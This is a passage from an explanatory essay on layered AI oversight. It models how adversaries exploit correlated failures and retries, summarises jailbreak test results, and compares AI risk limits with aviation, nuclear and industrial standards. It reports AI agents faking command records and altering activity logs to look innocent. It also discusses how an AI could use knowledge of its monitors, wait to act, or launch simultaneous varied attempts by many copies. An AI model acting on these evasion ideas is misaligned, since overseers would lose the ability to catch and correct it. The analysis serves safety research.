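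Layers may also share infrastructure, so that one stolen password or one outage disables several of them. In the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents read stored credentials, including some for a security monitoring tool. This shows how a break-in at one layer can endanger another, though it doesn't mean the agents switched the tool off.

Shared suppliers create similar links between organisations. Two companies that rent computers from the same cloud provider or use the same testing firm may inherit the same mistake. In Anthropic's three break-ins, the outside testing company shared Anthropic's mistaken belief that the models had no internet access, so it didn't provide an independent check.

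Finally, several layers may depend on the agent's own account of its work. A reviewer may read its summary of a code change, a monitor its written reasoning, and a manager its progress report. If the agent misunderstands what it has done, or lies about it, all three receive the same false information. The faked command records in the Hugging Face transcripts show that this can happen. Records made by the operating system or the network are a better source for at least one layer, because the agent doesn't write them.

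An agent that deliberately looks for these shared weaknesses can make joint failures much more common than accidents would suggest.

### Several weak layers or one strong one?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues for defence in depth in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He doesn't expect a single brilliant idea to solve AI safety, just as none has solved computer security. He also thinks developers must build much of the protection before they need it. For example, a newly discovered flaw is easier to repair if there is already a secure way to send updates to every affected computer.

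Barak particularly emphasizes detection. He recalls a colleague's remark that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm rather than its lock. Someone whose dangerous request is refused can rephrase it or look elsewhere until one attempt succeeds, but if a monitor is watching for suspicious patterns, they must avoid notice every time. A monitor that only alerts investigators can also be more sensitive than one that blocks actions, because a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work. However, detection helps only if someone responds before the damage is done.

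When every layer can block actions, false alarms accumulate. Three layers that each wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless actions would together flag about 1.2% if their errors didn't coincide. With a million actions a day, that is about 12,000 false alarms instead of the 4,000 from a single layer. Reviewers with so many alarms to check may start approving actions without reading them, which would weaken the human layer.

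Developers can reduce false alarms by letting a second check overrule the first, but then the second check is no longer an extra layer. In Claude Code's auto mode, letting a second stage clear actions that the fast first stage flagged removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the miss rate.

One strong layer can be better than several weaker ones. A single safeguard that misses 1% of attempts does slightly better than three that each miss 10%, when a tenth of those misses are common to all three. It probably also causes fewer false alarms and is easier to test. Extra safeguards add software that can have its own faults, and Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable for this reason. With a small budget, improving one good safeguard may achieve more than building two mediocre ones.

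A second layer is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first, even if it is less reliable by itself. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attempts. One candidate for the second layer misses 5%, but the first layer also misses four-fifths of those, so together they miss 4%. Another candidate misses 30% but is independent of the first layer, so together they miss 3%. The independent candidate is the better addition, even though it misses six times as many attempts when tested alone. To find this out, developers have to test each candidate on attempts that got past the first layer.

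## How does an adversary change the reliability needed?

Developers learn most about a second safeguard by testing it on attempts that got past the first. An adversary uses much the same method to find an attempt that gets past every safeguard.

### Average and worst-case reliability

A measured miss rate is an average over the cases in the test. Suppose attempts come in several kinds, where q₁ is the share of attempts that belong to the first kind, m₁ is the miss rate on that kind, and so on. Then:

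**average miss rate = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + q₃m₃ + …**

When an agent makes honest mistakes, how often it makes each kind doesn't depend on how often oversight misses that kind, so the overall miss rate is a weighted average across all kinds. An adversary makes only the kind of attempt that oversight misses most often, so the miss rate that matters is the one for that kind.

Suppose oversight always misses one rare kind of attempt, which makes up 1% of the total, and never misses any other. Its average miss rate is 1%, but an adversary who knows about the rare kind gets through every time. If every attempt instead has the same 1% chance of being missed, the adversary has no weakness to exploit and can only keep trying. Real oversight probably falls between these two cases.

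An adversary can also make layers fail together even when the layers have no weakness in common. Suppose a museum's guard is away on 5% of nights and its alarm is out of order on another, unrelated 5%. Both are missing on about one night a year, so a burglar who picks a night at random has a 1 in 400 chance of finding the building unprotected. A burglar who knows the guard's holidays and the repair schedule can wait for that night. Similarly, three independent layers that each miss 10% of attempts let only 0.1% past on average, but that average offers little protection against an adversary who can work out which attempts make up the 0.1%.

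Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured both ordinary failures and failures that people deliberately searched for. At Redwood Research, they built a filter for an AI model that continued short stories. The filter had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. They used injury to stand in for catastrophe because ordinary people can recognise it. They made the filter so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. In a test of 100,033 ordinary samples, 2,447 contained an injury and the filter missed two of them, or about 0.1%. Someone reading samples at random would have had to read about 50,000 to find one miss.

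People trying to find a failure needed 20 minutes on average, or 13 with a software tool. Ziegler and colleagues then retrained the filter on thousands of the failures people had found, a method called adversarial training. This raised the times to 44 and 26 minutes. On the ordinary samples, the filter missed two injuries both before and after retraining. The ordinary test therefore could not distinguish between the two filters, even though the retrained one took twice as long to beat.

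The comparison is not exact, because the people searching for failures only had to get past a looser setting of the filter than the one that produced the 0.1%. But Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that a team member later took about 40 minutes to find a glaring failure that passed the strict setting too. Redwood admitted that the project fell well short of its aim. It also suspected that much of the improvement came from the filter learning to spot its attackers' habits rather than injuries in general. If so, the filter would have been weaker against a new attacker with different habits than the times suggest.

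### What happens when an adversary can try again?

In the earlier example of a 1% miss rate and 365 attempts a year, suppose one adversary makes all the attempts and loses nothing when oversight blocks one. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 97%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about 1 in 36,000.

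Now suppose that the first detection ends the campaign, because the company bans the user or shuts down the AI system. Each attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability p, and overseers catch the adversary with probability c. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p − c, the attempt fails without anyone noticing, and the adversary can try again from the same position. If P is the chance that the campaign eventually succeeds, then

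P = p + (1 − p − c)P

because the adversary either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and again has a chance P of success. Collecting the terms in P gives P(p + c) = p, and so:

**chance that the campaign succeeds = p/(p + c)**

With p = 1% and c = 99%, the chance of a success falls from 97% to 1%, even though the miss rate is the same as before. Every attempt either succeeds or is blocked, and a block now ends the campaign, so the adversary gets only one attempt.

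The result depends on the ratio of p to c, so a low miss rate is not enough. If an attempt succeeds only once in a thousand tries, but overseers identify the adversary just as rarely, a patient adversary has a 50% chance of succeeding before being caught. Oversight that misses 5% of attempts and catches the adversary on all the others reduces that chance to 5%.

These figures assume that every detection leads to the adversary losing access. Refusing a request stops only one attempt, and the adversary can keep trying until a person or an automatic rule removes their access. If oversight blocks 99% of attempts but only one block in ten leads to a ban, then c is 9.9% and the adversary's chance of eventually succeeding rises from 1% to 9%. If one block in a hundred leads to a ban, that chance is 50%.

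Adversaries also learn from failure. The table compares an adversary whose chance of success stays at 1% with one whose chance doubles after every failed try, from 1% to 2%, 4% and so on until it reaches 100%.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | Success if p stays at 1% | Success if p doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 9% | 59% |
| 0% | certain eventually | certain by the eighth try |

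Learning makes no difference if the first failure is also the last, but it matters a great deal when failures have minor consequences. Catching adversaries early is therefore more valuable than the simple formula implies.

Ending one campaign does not stop the next adversary, however. If 365 people make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 97%, even if the company bans everyone it blocks. The same is true if one person makes the attempts from 365 accounts that the company cannot link to each other.

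Many copies of an AI system could have a similar advantage if they acted before anyone could respond. If a hundred copies each made one attempt at the same moment, with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. The developer would almost certainly catch some of the copies, but too late. The copies would gain most by trying different things, because a monitor that judges identical attempts the same way would stop all of them or none, leaving the chance at 1%.

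### How hard is it to misuse an AI model?

A person who wants to misuse an AI model usually sees little of the oversight around it. They can tell whether the model refused a request, but often not which safeguard intervened or whether anyone will read the log. They can study published research and copy methods that others have shared. Practising on a company's own service is risky because the company can inspect the attempts and close the account. They can avoid that risk by practising on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

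Much of the evidence on how hard misuse is comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body whose testers play the part of attackers and report weaknesses to developers. They measure how long it takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the second's. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. But by then it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

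Getting past the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse, the most heavily defended topic, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's testing team. Davies also found open-weight models 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. More capable models were barely better protected than less capable ones, and AISI attributes the differences in protection mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

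The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in 2026 Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. The 7-hour test covered a different topic, so the two times don't show that safeguards have got worse. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. If automation replaces expert labour, hours of human effort will become a less useful measure of how difficult an attack is.

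Safeguards can block most attempts and still fail against someone who keeps trying. In AISI tests of 22 models, 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. That is a success rate of about 3.4%, yet testers defeated all 22 models. If every attempt had a 3.4% chance of success, someone would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

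Making an attack take longer gives a company more time to notice the attacker. If successes and detections each occur at a steady rate, the formula p/(p + c) also works with rates per hour. Suppose a company takes an hour on average to notice an attacker and close the account. An attacker who needs 10 minutes on average to succeed has an 86% chance of succeeding before the account is closed, and one who needs 7 hours has a 12.5% chance. If the company takes a day on average, those chances rise to 99% and 77%. The fortyfold increase in effort that AISI measured protects a company much more if it also watches for repeated attempts. AISI's times do not include the chance that a company would have intervened.

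An attacker can also switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models in tests covering weapons of mass destruction, explosives and cyberattacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost for those two above $14,200. It used only basic attacks based on publicly documented techniques, so withstanding them is a minimum standard and does not show that the two stronger models are secure.

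An attacker has to get past every layer of one company's defences, but when companies offer competing models, the attacker needs only one that is capable enough and badly protected. For somebody who could use any of the four, defeating one cost $58, and making the strongest model ten times harder to defeat would not have changed that price. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because two of the four companies had built defences that withstood everything FAR.AI tried. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending against people who use AI to do as much harm as possible.

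Open-weight models are the extreme case. Their developers can't see private attempts, so c is close to zero, and they can't repair copies people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's assessment of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that once somebody shares a way past such a model's safeguards, others can use it indefinitely. AISI argues that safeguards on the most capable closed models can still delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

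### What if the adversary is an AI system?

An AI system that worked against its own oversight might start with information about how that oversight works. Its training data may include published research on how companies monitor AI. If it writes code inside an AI company, it may have access to parts of the software that monitors it. And if the monitor runs on the same base model, the system's own judgments of what looks suspicious are a fair guide to the monitor's.

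AISI tested how much an agent could find out about its surroundings. In April 2026, it reported that, despite initial precautions, an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating the agent and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment shows that agents can gather such information, but not that this one wanted to use it against anybody.

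Many AI systems begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, so later copies can't learn from a blocked attempt unless agents can leave each other messages, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack. But if a monitor's verdicts affect a model's rewards, training may favour bad behaviour that the monitor misses, even if the model never intended to evade it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some monitors out of training.

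In other respects an AI system is in a weaker position than a human attacker. A banned user can open another account or switch to a rival company's model. An AI system that has not escaped runs on computers its developer controls, and one clear detection may reveal a motive that every copy shares. The developer can then restrict all the copies at once, so c becomes the chance of catching at least one of them. The developer loses this advantage if it mistakes the attempt for an ordinary error or is unwilling to stop using a valuable model.

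A system that understood this would have reason to wait. If it valued success as much as it feared being shut down, for example, it would act only once p was greater than c. Good oversight could then deter some attempts and stop others, reducing two of the factors in the formula for expected catastrophes. But a long period without attempts would be weak evidence of safety, like a clean record in tests.

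In an incident at AISI, an agent persisted after a failure. The Cypriot news site Philenews reports in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that in July 2026, two models the institute was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to persuade a software developer to accept a malicious update. When this failed, the model altered the record of its activity to look innocent and considered creating another false identity to continue. Staff noticed the activity three days after it began.

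The model was apparently pursuing the goal of a cybersecurity test rather than trying to escape its overseers, so it was not fully an adversary. But its first failure did not end the campaign, and it could adapt before trying again, which are the two advantages that matter most in the calculation. AISI paused its riskiest tests afterwards. Before resuming them, it introduced real-time monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), which raises the chance of catching an agent between attempts.

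More capable systems may both succeed more often and be harder to catch. AISI's pre-release tests of new models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Modest changes in both success and detection rates have a large combined effect. If p rises from 1% to 3% while c falls from 30% to 10%, the adversary's chance of eventual success rises from about 3% to 23%.

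### Does an attacker need only one opening?

Yampolskiy's claim that one opening is enough relies on the common saying that defenders must succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich responded to this saying in TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). He accepts that an intruder may need to break into only one computer to compromise a whole organisation, but argues that the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to begin a response, and that an intruder who spreads to more computers leaves more signs. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, written by somebody who designs methods for detecting intruders, goes further and calls the saying a misunderstanding of how a typical cyberattack works.

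Both views fit into one formula. Suppose an attack needs m steps, and at each step the attacker can keep trying until they either succeed or get caught. If p and c are the same throughout, then:

**chance that the whole attack succeeds = (p/(p + c))^m**

| Chance of being caught, compared with chance of success | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never caught | 100% | 100% | 100% |
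| One-tenth as likely | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| Equally likely | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Ten times as likely | 9% | 0.0006% | practically zero |

The saying about one opening is right in the top row, where an attacker loses nothing by trying, and nearly right when a single quick step does the damage. Bejtlich's reply is right when the attack needs many steps and overseers have a reasonable chance of catching each one. An organisation that keeps poor records or ignores its alarms moves towards the top of the table, whatever safeguards it has bought. Bejtlich similarly says that detection depends on how much defenders can see, which security teams often don't control.

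His argument is weaker against an attacker who can do irreversible harm quickly. In TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), he concedes that intruders are harder to detect when they stay for less time and take less data. He considers this good for the defence, because such intruders also achieve less. That is usually true of people stealing files, but it would not be true of an AI system that needed only a few minutes of access to do something catastrophic.

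A recent AISI test shows how far AI models can get when no defenders respond. Two OpenAI models took control of the most sensitive part of a strongly protected simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An older model failed every time. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were there to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave them a better starting position than intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

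The typical run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a security team had been watching, with a 10% chance each hour of detecting and stopping the intrusion. The slower model would have had about a 1% chance of getting through a typical run without being stopped, and the faster one about 20%. To reduce the faster model's chance to 1%, the team would have needed a 25% chance of stopping it each hour.

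## How low a failure rate do other industries and AI rules demand?

A security team that accepts a 1% chance of losing to an intruder is deciding how much risk is tolerable. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and industrial machinery made similar decisions decades ago and published the failure rates they would accept. AI rules have so far mostly described acceptable risk in words rather than numbers.

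### Aircraft

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. "Catastrophic" means at least two deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. To calculate the average, the manufacturer divides the predicted number of occurrences across all aircraft of that type, over their working lives, by the total hours they are expected to fly.

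The number dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours.

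One in a billion is therefore the limit for a single type of failure, and the limit for a whole aircraft is about a hundred times higher. If a fleet flew 100 million hours a year with all 100 conditions at their limit, about ten aircraft a year would fail catastrophically. The FAA stresses that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that a good calculation isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

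Manufacturers meet the target mainly through design. They must assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and ensure that its failure cannot be catastrophic. They must also treat multiple failures as one unless they can show that the failures are independent. They install duplicate systems and keep them physically apart, build in warnings to alert the crew to faults, and leave margins for unforeseen conditions. They must eliminate dangerous hidden faults where practical and limit how long any that remain can go unnoticed.

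In its guidance, the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on mistakes by pilots or maintenance staff. Instead, it asks specialists to check that people will recognise a warning and have time to act. By that standard, nobody could assign a one-in-a-billion failure rate to an AI safeguard that depends on an engineer reading an alert.

### Nuclear reactors

For nuclear power, the usual measure is core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. Rates are given per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals included no numerical limit on core damage, but its advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in 1987 (NRC, 1997). The NRC uses its safety goals to shape general rules, not to license particular reactors, so this figure is a benchmark rather than a condition for running a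 plant.

Engineers estimate the risk of core damage by tracing sequences of failures, such as a power cut followed by the loss of the backup generators, and adding up their probabilities. Operators reduce this risk by installing several cooling systems and power sources. If the core melts, a strong containment building may keep the radioactive material inside, so core damage is not necessarily a disaster for the public.

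The record is long enough to compare with the target. Three accidents have severely damaged the cores of large commercial power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the comparison is:

- **Target:** 20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2 cases of core damage.
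- **Record, counting accidents:** 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years.
- **Record, counting reactors:** 5 in 20,000, or 1 in 4,000 reactor-years.

At the American benchmark rate, the world's reactors would have had two accidents. They have had three, which damaged five reactors, so their record is one and a half times worse than the benchmark if we count accidents and two and a half times worse if we count reactors. Three accidents could easily be bad luck, since the chance of three or more would be about 32%. Five damaged reactors would be harder to explain that way if they had failed independently, but a single tsunami knocked out the power at all three in Fukushima. Including earlier partial meltdowns, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would make the record worse. However, two of the three accidents happened outside the United States, under other regulators.

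The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that plant owners' risk calculations are too optimistic. It says that the calculations cover only damage to the core, not the danger from used fuel stored in pools, and that the NRC sets no minimum standards for them.

### Safety equipment in industry

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as a device that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels. The figures below come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

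| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The middle column applies to equipment that has to act no more than once a year, and the right-hand column to equipment that acts more often or runs continuously. To reach a higher level, engineers need a lower calculated failure rate, stricter checks during development and usually more redundancy.

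The chance of failing when needed is a very similar measure to the miss rate in AI oversight. If dangerous attempts were rare, the earlier invented example, with its miss rate of 1%, would fall on the border between levels 1 and 2. But it faces 365 dangerous attempts a year, so the right-hand column applies. Its 3.65 misses a year come to about 1 in 2,400 per hour, roughly 40 times the most that even level 1 allows.

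### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that no target could prevent some kinds of accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island, he identified two properties of dangerous technologies. In a *complex* system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't follow at the time. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving no time to stop and think. Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

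Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, people on the spot must be free to investigate and improvise, but in a tightly coupled one, everyone must follow a central plan immediately. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected. On US Navy aircraft carriers, they found that in an emergency authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and that even junior sailors could halt a landing. These *high-reliability organisations*, which also included air traffic control centres, trained constantly, had people check one another's work and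 treated small mistakes as warnings. This answers Perrow's management dilemma, since the same crew can follow a central plan in calm periods and improvise in a crisis.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. In one of his cases, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring in the alarm system, which was itself a safeguard, set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters until an officer stopped them.

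Perrow claimed that accidents in such systems are inevitable in the long run, while the Berkeley group showed that good organisations can make them rare. Both can be right. If one reactor melts down every few thousand reactor-years, meltdowns are rare but still happen eventually.

### What AI lacks

Aviation and nuclear power have several advantages that AI oversight mostly doesn't.

Engineers in these industries understand why parts fail. They can measure how quickly metal cracks or how often a pump stops, and use those rates to calculate the risk of failure. AI developers have no comparable theory for when a language model will do something dangerous or when a monitor will fail to notice it.

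Their technology also changes slowly. The FAA's probability figures have stayed the same since the Concorde programme, and one airliner design may fly for decades. The high-reliability organisations also ran equipment their crews knew well. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so one model's record may be weak evidence about the next.

Engineers in those industries can often check that backups are independent. According to Foom, a science journalism website, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have said they intend to use defence in depth. Leonard Dung, whose study with Mai found that common alignment techniques share many weaknesses, told Foom there had been little systematic thinking about what this approach means for AI.

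Aviation has had decades to build a system for reporting accidents and near misses, so airlines can learn from each other's mistakes. The AI industry is only starting to build one. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU also requires reports of serious incidents.

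### Why accident targets don't cover attacks

A system that never had an accident could still be sabotaged. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers have to consider, and the NRC's 1986 safety goals also leave it out. Like the burglar in the museum example, an attacker can make independent safeguards fail together, so a figure calculated from the failure rates of separate parts doesn't include the risk of sabotage.

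Industries usually treat attacks separately from accidents. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, for example, publishes a code of practice on security threats to railway safety, written for engineers who already manage accidents. Nuclear regulators specify the kind of armed attack that guards must be able to defeat, but don't set an acceptable frequency of successful attacks. The equivalent for AI would specify which adversaries oversight must withstand, what those adversaries know, and how long oversight must withstand them.

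### Proposals for a numerical limit on AI risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for stating how much AI risk is too much. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Most companies instead use *capability thresholds*, which require more safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

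Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. If the limits for different dangers use the same unit, such as expected deaths, the company can spend consistently across them. Companies can also still look for cheaper ways of meeting the limit. But there is little data on AI disasters, so the estimates are unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Regulators could make it harder to skew the estimates by asking separate experts to estimate each step towards a disaster, with none of them estimating the final probability.

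As a compromise, they propose using the two kinds of threshold together. A company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm and what level of ability would push the risk over that limit. Reaching that level triggers stronger safeguards. They recommend relying mainly on such triggers until risk estimates improve, and they don't propose a numerical risk limit for AI. The AIGI (2025), a governance research group at Oxford, similarly suggests sorting AI systems into tiers by the harm they might be expected to cause, with required safeguards for each tier.

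Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested that the risk of human extinction from AI should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year, and that developers should have to prove they meet such a limit before releasing a system. He reasons that people already demand that the chance of a reactor meltdown be very low, and extinction would be far worse.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that AI companies should calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project that built the first atomic bomb. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculation, later rejected this account and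 said the disaster was physically impossible. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed on it, governments would feel pressure to adopt common safety rules. He is mainly asking companies to calculate the risk, whereas Russell proposes a limit on it.

### What do the rules require?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and may proceed only if the risks are "acceptable". They define levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and justify which levels they accept. They must also leave a safety margin, in case their tests underestimated the model or someone bypasses the safeguards.

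The Code does not set a highest acceptable probability, and even lets companies give their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must set it in advance, so they can't relax it when they want to release a model. Koessler and colleagues hoped for this as one of the benefits, though a company could still choose a loose limit at the start.

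California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident of certain kinds. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't say how likely such an incident must be for the risk to count as "material". Large developers must publish their own thresholds and explain how they apply them.

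Companies' own frameworks follow the same pattern. Some of the wording below may have changed since the dates given, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy.

| Rule, framework or proposal | Does it set a probability? | How it describes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No | Risks must be "acceptable", by criteria the developer sets in advance |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
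| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | No | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | No | Developers reduce risks to "manageable levels" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024) | No | Risks stay "below acceptable levels" |
| Koessler and colleagues | No | Regulators or companies should define limits |
| Tegmark | No | Companies should calculate the risk of losing control |
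| Russell | Yes | About 1 in 100 million a year for extinction |

Vague words have some advantages. An inaccurate number could give people unjustified confidence, and a duty to use the best available safeguards is easier to check than a probability nobody can measure. But a company and a regulator could both call a risk "acceptable" while one means a 1 in 100 chance per year and the other means 1 in a million.

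### Where would 1 in 274 stand?

In the invented example, the annual risk of catastrophe was about 1 in 274. The table compares this with limits from other fields. For accidents killing 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits that vary by a factor of 100,000 across countries and industries. The last column shows the miss rate that would bring the example's risk down to each limit, still assuming 365 attempts a year and one miss in 1,000 ending in catastrophe.

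| Limit | Highest annual probability | How far the example exceeds it | Miss rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at one US reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 37 times | 1 in 3,650 |
| 1,000 deaths, loosest limit | 1 in a million | 3,650 times | 1 in 365,000 |
| Human extinction (Russell) | 1 in 100 million | 365,000 times | 1 in 36.5 million |
| 1,000 deaths, strictest limit | 1 in 100 billion | 365 million times | 1 in 36.5 billion |

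The example doesn't meet even the loosest of these limits, and most of them concern events far smaller than what counts as a catastrophe for AI. The American benchmark also applies to each reactor separately, whereas 1 in 274 is the total risk from all the example's agents. A hundred reactors, each exactly at the benchmark, would together have about a 1% chance of core damage a year.

Comparing AI with natural risks to humanity is more sensible than scaling up a rule for factories, which would produce absurd numbers. An accident that kills 1,000 people with a probability of one in a million a year causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low, an event that killed eight billion people could have a probability of only about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Humanity already lives with a much larger danger, since Ord estimates the risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 a century,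 or about 1 in a million a year. Russell's proposed limit is a hundredth of that natural risk, so AI that met it would add little to the danger.

### Should benefits change the limit?

Some regulators allow more risk when an activity is more useful. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators took the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation, with benefit measured by company revenue, and applied it to shipping. Britain and other countries also consider the cost of safety. Above a certain level, a risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. In a band below that level, operators must keep reducing the risk until further improvements would cost grossly more than they were worth.

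This reasoning could justify a higher limit for AI. If AI cured common diseases or helped prevent pandemics, refusing it would also lead to deaths. People would be safer with an AI that added a 1 in 274 annual risk of catastrophe if it also removed a 1 in 100 risk from other causes. But Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue is a poor measure of such benefits because it may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

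The people who benefit may also not be the people in danger. An airline passenger chooses to fly and gets most of the benefit, but an AI catastrophe would affect everyone, including people who never used AI or agreed to the risk. How much risk is acceptable also depends on whether waiting means losing the benefits or only delaying them. If developers could provide the same cures five years later at a tenth of the risk, the only benefit of accepting the extra risk would be having those cures five years sooner, though that may matter a great deal to someone who is ill now.

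### Should it depend on what rivals do?

A company might argue that holding back is pointless if a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI has to say so publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception.

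The argument is strongest for misuse. A criminal who can already get dangerous instructions from one company's model gains little from a second source, so it makes sense to measure the *marginal risk*, the danger a new model adds to what already exists. The argument is weaker if each company's AI could escape control independently of the others, because a second dangerous system adds a second chance of disaster.

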